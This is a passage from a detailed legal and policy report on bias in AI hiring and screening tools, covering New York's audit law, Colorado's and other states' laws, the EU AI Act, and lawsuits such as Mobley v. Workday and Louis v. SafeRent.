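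The agency took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had already posted audits. The agency's review could therefore find flawed audits but not missing ones.

The agency relied mainly on complaints to find missing audits, and it received few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. An employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply to it will post no audit and send no notice, so its candidates are unlikely to know about the tool or complain about it.

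The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technology office and to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The lack of evidence for widespread violations is therefore not very reassuring. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which may provide more information.

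### Colorado's first act and the xAI lawsuit

In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed a broader law, Senate Bill 24-205, which covered lending, housing, insurance and other important decisions as well as employment. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and complete regular impact assessments. The act did not prescribe a statistic such as the impact ratio, but a deployer could hardly have assessed the risk of discrimination without some kind of test.

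On 9 April 2026, before the act took effect, the AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the complaint alleges that the act violates free speech and other constitutional rights. xAI objected in particular to an exemption for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Two weeks later, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that deployers who must monitor results and correct disparities will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

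The federal argument is right that a duty of reasonable care with no stated threshold gives a cautious company a reason to equalise its results across groups, even where the remaining gap is justified. But a company can also respond to a disparity by dropping a useless input or correcting a bad label.

The court has not ruled on these arguments. On 27 April, at the parties' request, it temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the act or any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

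### What replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's AI act on 14 May 2026, five weeks after xAI sued. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* notes that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead gives individuals rights from 1 January 2027.

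Suppose that in February 2027 a Colorado employer rejects the payroll clerk from the first section after a screening tool ranked her application. The employer must already have given notice that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and tell her how to find out the tool's name, version and developer and what kinds of personal data it used. If the parser misread her degree, she can have the mistake corrected, but she cannot demand that the score itself be corrected. She can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with thousands of rejected applicants may try to use that phrase to avoid reviews. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output.

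These rights could help her if the tool made a mistake in her case. They are much less useful against bias, because the explanation would not include how often the tool advances women compared with men.

The new act covers more tools than New York's law. It applies whenever a tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, including by ranking or scoring people, so it would probably cover the employer that gave equal weight to three criteria. It also gives companies an indirect reason to test, because both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law. A court must divide the fault between them, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own conduct.

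The details depend on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. Byte Back (2026) reports that a draft published in August set standards for when a tool materially influences a decision, what a rejection notice must contain and what counts as meaningful human review. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the attorney general held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules. The attorney general does not seem to have adopted final rules by early December.

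Even with final rules, the act will probably be unenforceable at first. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the April order protects companies from action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI had not requested one by mid-November and has until 28 days after the rules are adopted to do so.

### Duties to test and bans on discriminatory results

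Other states have mostly regulated the results of hiring tools without requiring tests. An employer can meet a testing requirement while still using a biased tool, but a ban on discriminatory results applies even if the employer never measured them.

| Law | Does it require a bias test? | Does it ban discriminatory results? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | No |
| Colorado, 2024 act (never took effect) | In effect, through impact assessments | It required reasonable care to prevent them |
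| Colorado, 2026 act | No | No, it leaves this to existing discrimination law |
| California, employment regulations | No, but a test can count as evidence | Yes |
| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | No | Yes |

California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The regulations do not require bias tests, but an employer's efforts to test for bias, or the lack of them, can be evidence in a discrimination case.

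Separate rules under California's privacy law take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only where a tool makes decisions without meaningful human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that these businesses must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human. One exception covers tools that only assess ability to do a job and work "without unlawfully discriminating". An employer relying on this exception would be wise to have test results that support it.

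In Illinois, House Bill 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act from 1 January 2026. According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the amendment's two main parts are a duty to give notice of AI use and a ban on using AI to discriminate in employment. The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions, and specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The earlier hypothetical firm, whose model scored applicants by postcode alone, could be liable under this ban. But the amendment does not require employers to compare results across groups, so the firm might not discover the problem until somebody sued.

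Connecticut's CART Act began to apply on 1 October 2026. In the notices that federal law requires before mass layoffs, employers must now state whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). This will help researchers count such layoffs, but it won't show whether the AI chose more people from one group than another.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty to test on developers, which it calls providers. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for purposes such as hiring, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance or deciding on public benefits. Three of its articles are the most relevant to bias:

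- **Article 10 (data).** Developers must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative.
- **Article 15 (accuracy).** The system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it.
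- **Article 27 (fundamental rights).** Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must describe which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them and what they will do if it does.

Article 10 requires developers to consider what their data are supposed to measure, as well as how many people from each group the data include. Considering what the data measured might have exposed the use of cost as a stand-in for illness in the American hospital software. The article covers much less of what deployers decide later, such as the cut-off. Article 27 requires an assessment from some deployers, mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders and insurers. Ordinary private employers do not have to do this assessment, which requires a description of risks but not a statistical test.

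The act sets no maximum gap between groups. Developers of hiring and credit systems check their own compliance, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. These developers also don't have to publish their results by group.

#### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and some other traits (but not sex or age). Developers need this data to compare groups by those traits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, widened an exception that had allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a also permits, but does not require, deployers of those systems and developers and deployers of other AI to do so.

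The processing must be "strictly necessary", and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must secure the data it processes, document why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the European Commission proposed a weaker test of simple necessity, which the legislators rejected.

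The condition that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data could make testing difficult. An employer often holds the applicants' data while the vendor holds the model, so on a literal reading the employer could not send the vendor applicants' ethnicities to investigate a disparity. The employer could still calculate selection rates itself from the tool's outputs. The deletion rule may also make testing harder, since an employer that has corrected one version of a tool may have to collect new data to test the next.

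#### The new dates

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The wider permission to use sensitive data |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
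| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly after that date or they are meant for public authorities. A private employer could therefore keep using an old screening tool indefinitely without its developer having to meet Article 10. The exemption matters more for simple scoring models that vendors leave unchanged for years than for tools built on language models, which developers replace often.

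### Whether the law should require tests

The best argument for mandatory tests is that people harmed by a biased tool cannot detect the bias themselves. A rejected applicant sees one outcome, but a disparate impact claim starts with results for whole groups, which only the employer or vendor has. Voluntary testing has left large gaps, as the welfare agencies in Rotterdam and France showed. Publishing audits also lets others check the work. The Comptroller could find 17 potential problems that the city had missed only because the 32 companies had posted their audits.

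One objection is that a required test may be too narrow to be very useful. New York's audit does not cover age or check whether the tool can identify good workers. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits done under the law, and they list the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the law's weaknesses. Their firm sells auditing software, so it would benefit from more thorough audits, but both criticisms are consistent with what the rules require. Adding age would be simple, at least for employers that know their applicants' ages.

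Mandatory publication can also discourage testing. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 gives plaintiffs evidence against it, so it may instead give the tool's score slightly less formal weight and claim that the law no longer applies. The small number of audits in New York is consistent with this, but doesn't prove that employers avoided audits deliberately. Letting employers submit results confidentially to a regulator would weaken the incentive to avoid testing, but would also remove the outside scrutiny that exposed the flawed audits.

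Business groups object to the cost. Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost companies, and it is reasonable to ask for one. The calculations in New York's audit are simple, and most of the cost probably comes from collecting reliable data and paying the auditor.

The Justice Department's argument about demographic calibration is weaker against New York's law than against Colorado's first act, because New York does not require an employer to change anything after an audit. Publishing the results still puts some pressure on employers to improve the figures, and an employer might respond by unlawfully adjusting scores.

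New York's experience is mainly evidence against letting employers decide privately whether the law covers them and then relying on complaints to enforce it. The city could require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses an AI hiring tool and, if it has no audit, why it believes it doesn't need one. The agency could then investigate missing audits. Colorado's notices may soon show which employers use such tools, but researchers would still have to ask those employers for their selection rates.

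## Lawsuits over hiring software

No court has found that Workday's hiring tools discriminate, although the main lawsuit over them, *Mobley v. Workday*, is nearly four years old. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco has so far mainly decided which claims may go ahead. At that stage, an American judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so a ruling for the plaintiff is little evidence of how the software behaves.

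### What Mobley alleges

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening features and been rejected every time. One was a job he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. Some rejections came within hours, or early in the morning when no recruiter was likely to be at work. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically black college, which could have signalled his race.

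A long run of rejections is suspicious, but bad luck or strong competition can also cause one. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), drawing on Reuters in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports testimony from a Workday witness that employers received over 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made over 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. An applicant with those odds at every job would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row, but an applicant with a 2% chance at each job would have a 13% chance. Having attended Morehouse is also ambiguous evidence, since Karvonen and Marks found that the language models they tested favoured applicants linked to the college.

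The plaintiffs now challenge three features:

| Feature | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low | Workday |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits a job | HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 |
| Fetch | Suggests past applicants to recruiters for open jobs | HiredScore |

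Mobley's earlier complaint focused on another feature, the Workday Assessment Connector. He alleged that it learned which candidates an employer disfavoured and then recommended fewer people like them. Workday says the connector only links employers to other companies' tests.

Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics" and that customers keep full control of hiring. The statement about training is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment but a weak one to a claim of disparate impact, because the tools may still rely on proxies.

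### Whether a vendor can be an employer's agent

The federal discrimination statutes apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint on similar grounds but let him file another. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* lists the three theories in his second complaint: Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him.

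Before a hearing in May 2024, the court sent both sides written questions, including one, quoted in Workforce Bulletin, about whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that rejected every graduate of a historically black college. If the statutes did not cover vendors, nobody might be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers they do cover might not know that the service rejected those graduates.

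Lin accepted the agent theory in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 12 July 2024). The statutes cover an employer's agents, and an employer cannot avoid liability by outsourcing hiring. She held that a vendor can be an agent if the employer delegates a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates.

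Most software vendors would still not count as an employer's agent. Lin gave the example of an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40 (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. According to the complaint, Workday's tools did play a part, because they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

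The distinction is harder to apply when the vendor and the employer both contribute to a rejection. In a March 2025 brief, Workday gives the example of a customer that sets the software to reject anyone unwilling to relocate. That use seems similar to the spreadsheet. If the customer instead rejects everyone whose skills match the software rates as "low", the customer has chosen the cut-off, but Workday's model has determined who falls below it. On Lin's reasoning, Workday could well be an agent in that case.

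Lin rejected the employment agency theory. She also dismissed the claims that Workday intended to discriminate, which left Mobley with disparate impact.

### The age collective

Mobley then asked to pursue his age claim on behalf of other applicants. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), the federal law that protects workers aged 40 and over, allows this through a collective action, a procedure borrowed from wage law. People must opt in, and they must be "similarly situated". Judges in California usually assess similarity twice, first relying mostly on the complaint and then, more strictly, after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Approval at the first stage leads only to a notice inviting people to join.

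Lin gave the first approval on 16 May 2025 in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). To belong to the collective, a person must be at least 40 and have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

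Her main reason was that Mobley had alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system. Whether that system has a disparate impact on people over 40 has the same answer for every member, so their claims would succeed or fail together.

Workday replied that it does not recommend candidates. Lin noted that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations" and that a "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match could count as denying a recommendation. Workday also argued that there could be no single policy because each customer decides which features to turn on. Lin answered that the collective already excludes people whose applications never went through the AI. Differences between employers did not defeat the claim either. In an earlier case about promotions at Costco, the court had allowed a nationwide analysis even though some regions showed no sign of discrimination.

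Lin also did not require members to be equally qualified. She reasoned that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer without being the best candidate. That injury is enough to seek an order stopping the practice, although qualifications could matter later when the court decides who gets damages. Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period and that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin rejected this objection: "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

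The reasoning is persuasive for a decision about notices, but it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether the policy is unified. It may not be if employers' preferences cause most of any disparity, and Lin expressly allowed Workday to present evidence of that later. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to KCCR Radio.

### Whether age law protects applicants from disparate impact

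In January 2026 Workday challenged the age claim, arguing that the ADEA lets employees sue over disparate impact but not applicants. The statute's wording gives this argument some support, because the relevant paragraph forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive people of opportunities because of age, while the matching paragraph of Title VII also mentions applicants. The full benches of the Seventh and Eleventh Circuit appeals courts have read the ADEA as Workday does. Workday also argued that Congress had tried and failed to amend the statute to cover applicants, which would have been unnecessary if it already covered them.

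Lin's own court had ruled the other way in 2017, in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*. Workday argued that *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) had removed the basis for that decision. The EEOC has long read the ADEA as protecting applicants, but in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

Lin ruled for the applicants on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). She reasoned that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based on failed amendments, and that *Loper Bright* did not undermine *Rabin* because *Rabin* had not depended on deference to the EEOC. She also relied on the older doctrine of *Skidmore v. Swift*, which *Loper Bright* left in place. Under *Skidmore*, a judge may give an agency's interpretation as much weight as its reasoning deserves, and Lin found the EEOC's interpretation persuasive.

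Workday wanted to appeal immediately. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused because an appeal in the middle of the case would not move it forward. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, could therefore still reject the age claim after years of litigation.

The ADEA also makes it easier for defendants to justify a practice that disadvantages older workers. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can rely on a "reasonable factor other than age" even if an alternative would have done less harm. A plaintiff could therefore win a race claim under Title VII by identifying a less discriminatory model, but could not win an age claim that way.

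### Claims under California law

The plaintiffs also seek to hold Workday liable under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March, Lin dismissed most of these claims because the complaint did not connect the alleged discrimination to California. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters, and that the screening and rejection of applicants also originate there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she let the claims proceed on 22 June 2026.

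Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin disagreed, citing *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a company that medically screened job applicants for employers. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. Workday also objected that California was regulating decisions made elsewhere. Lin replied that conduct inside California is not "extraterritorial" just because the rejected applicant lives in another state.

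If higher courts agree, an applicant in Ohio could use California law against Workday or any other vendor that runs its screening from California, without first proving a case against the employer in Ohio.

The June order also revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has survived cancer and has asthma. In March Lin had found that the complaint gave no facts to explain how the tools might disadvantage people with physical disabilities. The new version alleges that the tools can pick up proxies for disability, such as medical leave, interrupted employment and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. This is plausible, but the plaintiffs have yet to prove that Workday's models do this. Lin struck out two additions that she had not authorised: another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it screens its own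 applicants with the same tools.

### What an applicant can find out

A person who applies through Workday can usually see whose platform it is, but not which features the employer has switched on. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, shows its rating to the employer but not to the applicant. Workday argued in 2025 that people receiving a notice would have no way to tell whether the company had "denied" them a recommendation. A fast rejection is weak evidence that AI was involved, because an employer can set the software to reject anyone who gives the wrong answer to a question about relocation.

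The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the applicant records they need to compare selection rates, because those records belong to Workday's customers. In 2025 Lin thought Workday could probably get the records needed for sending notices, because its contracts make an exception for court orders. But on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, held that the exception does not give Workday legal "control" of the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that some employers had responded to subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

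Lin sent back the question of whether Workday at least possessed the data, since they sit on its servers. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the answer in July was no. The data are in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to enter freely. The plaintiffs also cannot get Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, because Beeler ruled that the tests are privileged.

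Because Workday uses the tools itself, she did order it to hand over reports it files with the government about its own workforce. These can show what Workday knew about disparities in its hiring, but they are a poor substitute for customers' records because the standard federal report counts employees by race and sex but not by age.

### The fight over a class action

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. A class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out, so the case could cover far more people than the age collective. The plaintiffs must support this request with evidence, not just allegations.

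The plaintiffs suing Workday argue that the same tools screened applicants before recruiters saw them at many employers. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports their allegation that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also cite the speed of some rejections as a sign that no person had reviewed the application.

Both sides can use the Supreme Court's decision in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart as a class over pay and promotions, because thousands of local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. But it said that a biased test given to every applicant would raise a common question. The plaintiffs want Lin to treat Workday's software as such a test, while Workday wants her to treat recruiters' decisions like those of Wal-Mart's managers.

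Workday filed its opposition on 10 November, along with a motion to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and makes these arguments:

- Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
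- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge whether Workday acted as an agent only job by job.
- For most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the AI ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

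The three features came from two builders, which is a good reason to doubt that one statistic can describe them all. It is a weaker reason to refuse to certify any class, because a judge can divide people by feature and Candidate Skills Match is the same product wherever it runs. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to prove a disparity, but they are not evidence that the tools treat older applicants fairly. Workday says nobody can show who was scored, although the records that would show it are in its customers' accounts.

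Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Neither will decide whether the tools discriminate.

### Why causation is hard to prove

The comparison between 112 and nearly 500 employers weakens the inference Mobley first asked the court to draw. If applicants are rejected just as often where the AI is off, repeated rejections are not evidence that the AI caused them. But reported rejections are a crude measure, because most applications fail at any employer and people who got the job have less reason to join a lawsuit.

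A tool could have a large effect that does not show up in such reports. Suppose employers interview 20% of younger applicants. The table gives the share of older applicants they interview.

| | Before some employers enable the feature | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Employers that enable it | 18% (impact ratio 0.90) | 14% (0.70) |
| Employers that never do | 18% (0.90) | 18% (0.90) |

Afterwards, older applicants get interviews 14% of the time at employers that enabled the feature and 18% of the time at those that did not. Someone who applied for ten jobs at each group would expect 1.4 and 1.8 interviews, a difference too small to notice. But the impact ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.70 only at the employers that enabled the feature.

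Such a comparison would be much better evidence of causation than any applicant's history of rejections. It would require applicants' ages, the dates when each employer changed its settings, and enough information about jobs and qualifications to compare similar applicants for similar jobs. Graduation years could stand in for some ages, as Lin suggested for the notices, but Workday says the plaintiffs sometimes left out details that would reveal their ages. An employer might also have rewritten its job adverts or changed recruiters in the same month as its settings, which would make the effect of the settings harder to isolate.

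Even if the plaintiffs showed a clear effect, the parties could still dispute whether the software or the recruiters caused it. A "low" rating harms nobody if the recruiter ignores it. The University of Washington experiment showed that software can do harm even when recruiters are free to overrule it, but the plaintiffs would still need records of what recruiters did with Workday's ratings.

### Cases that take other routes

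Other applicants have avoided some of these problems by suing the employer, relying on disability law, or leaving bias out of the claim.

| Case | Target | What the claim depends on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* | Employer | An explicit age limit | Settled in 2023 for $365,000 |
| *Harper v. Sirius XM* | Employer | Racial bias in the screening of applicants | No reported ruling that the tool discriminated |
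| Complaint about Intuit and HireVue | Employer and vendor | Barriers for a deaf applicant, and race | No reported finding by either agency |
| *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* | Vendor | Secret reports on applicants | No reported ruling on the merits |

#### iTutorGroup: a rule in the code

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged in 2022 that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified people this way. An applicant discovered the rule by submitting the same application twice. The version with the real birthdate failed, and the one with a more recent birthdate led to an interview.

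That was a matched-pair test with a single pair. One pair was convincing because the software applied a fixed rule, which a single changed answer could reveal. The same test would work less well on a model that combines hundreds of inputs. The EEOC claimed disparate treatment, so it didn't need an impact ratio or a theory of agency. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled, so the case set no precedent. The software's rule was closer to Lin's spreadsheet than to machine learning, though people often call the case the first AI discrimination settlement.

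#### Sirius XM: suing the employer

Arshon Harper, a black applicant representing himself, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in federal court in Michigan in August 2025. He alleges that the company rejected him for about 150 jobs after screening applications with software from iCIMS, and that the software relied on proxies for race such as postcodes and colleges. He claims disparate treatment and disparate impact.

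Because Harper is suing the company that was hiring, he does not have to prove that a vendor was its agent. Sirius XM should also have records of its own applicants, so he can ask the defendant for data that the *Mobley* plaintiffs have had to seek from hundreds of employers. But his rejections all come from one company and may share a cause other than discrimination. He would still have to show that the software produced a racial gap across applicants generally, and paying for that analysis is difficult without a lawyer.

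#### Intuit and HireVue: disability and speech

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman identified as D.K. She worked for Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit had her take a video interview on HireVue's platform and refused her request for human-generated captions. It then rejected her and gave her feedback that included advice to practise "active listening".

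The ACLU argues that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers and for people who speak some dialects, so a system that scores transcripts could give them lower scores because of transcription errors. Disability law also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, so if Intuit unreasonably refused captions, D.K. could win on that ground without statistics about other deaf applicants, which would be hard to gather.

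Both companies reject the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit did not use one of its AI assessments for this job. If that is true, it would defeat the claim about biased scoring but not the claim about captions. D.K. could not have known from the interview screen whether a model was scoring her.

#### Eightfold: a claim without proof of bias

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, allege that Eightfold collected information about applicants from unverified third-party sources, without their knowledge or consent, and ranked them by "likelihood of success", according to HR Dive. The legal question is whether such scores trigger duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). The plaintiffs do not have to show that anybody was treated worse because of a protected trait.

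The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers more than credit. A company that assembles information about people and sells reports on them to employers must follow accuracy rules and let people dispute mistakes. The employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining a report, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. For wilful violations, the statute allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss. For a million applicants, damages would total $100 million to $1 billion.

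The lawsuit against Eightfold depends on whether the company is more like a background-check company or a supplier of software that analyses an employer's own files. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide, and denies scraping social media. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they could show that Eightfold added information from other sources. In a federal court they would also have to show a concrete harm, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act is not enough on its own.

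If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see what a vendor had told an employer about them and correct any errors before the employer turned them down. That would remove much of the secrecy that has slowed *Mobley*. But the FCRA offers no remedy when a model uses a fully accurate report and still disadvantages older people.

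## Claims over lending, tenant screening, insurance and advertising

Claims over housing, credit and advertising have gone further than the case against Workday. In most of those that have ended, the company settled and changed its practices without admitting wrongdoing. The vendor won the only one of these cases to reach trial.

| Case | Main legal basis | Outcome | Testing it imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
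| *Louis v. SafeRent* | Fair Housing Act, Massachusetts housing law | Settlement in 2024, no admission | Outside validation before the company scores voucher holders again |
| *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* | Fair Housing Act | Ruling for the vendor after a trial, upheld in 2026 | None |
| Massachusetts and Earnest | Consumer protection and fair lending law | Settlement in 2025, no admission | Annual fair lending tests |
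| *Huskey v. State Farm* | Fair Housing Act | Preliminary rulings only | None so far |
| *United States v. Meta* | Fair Housing Act | Settlement in 2022, no admission | Outside checks against numerical targets |
| Dutch and French complaints about Meta | Sex equality law | Non-binding findings in 2025 | None that binds Meta |

### A tenant score that ignored housing vouchers

Mary Louis, a black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent a flat using a housing voucher, a public subsidy that a housing agency pays directly to the landlord. The voucher covered about 69% of her rent. The management company rejected her because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from landlords and employers, but the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening".

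Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, summarizes the complaint's account of how the SafeRent score works. The score runs from 200 to 800 and combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions. The landlord chooses a minimum score, and SafeRent recommends accepting the applicant, declining them or accepting them with conditions. Landlords cannot change the formula or see its weights.

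The score did not account for vouchers. If the rent were $2,000, the housing agency would pay $1,380 for Louis, so the landlord would risk $620 a month in unpaid rent. A score based on debts of every kind could easily overstate that risk. The mistake resembles the hospital software's use of cost as a stand-in for illness.

Louis and another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022 under the federal Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law, which forbids discrimination against people who pay with vouchers. They had no figures on who had been rejected because of their SafeRent Score, so they relied on national credit data. The median credit score was 612 for black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. They argued that if the SafeRent Score depends heavily on credit, black and Hispanic applicants must fail more often.

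Judge Kelley ruled that this was enough for the case to continue. Because SafeRent had kept its weights secret, she would not penalise the plaintiffs for an "informational disadvantage". She also rejected the company's argument that the act did not apply to it because landlords make the decisions. At a trial, however, the national medians would have been weak evidence. The plaintiffs wanted to represent black and Hispanic voucher holders, and because everyone with a voucher has a low income, the racial gap in credit scores may be smaller among voucher holders than in the whole population.

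The case never reached a trial. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. It also accepted three restrictions for five years:

- With its "affordable" model, it gives landlords the underlying records but no score or recommendation.
- With its other models, it gives a score only if the landlord certifies that the applicant has no voucher.
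- It can bring back a score for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation that both sides accept, finds the score valid for them.

The *Final Approval Order* (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) made the agreement binding in November and preserved the court's power to enforce it.

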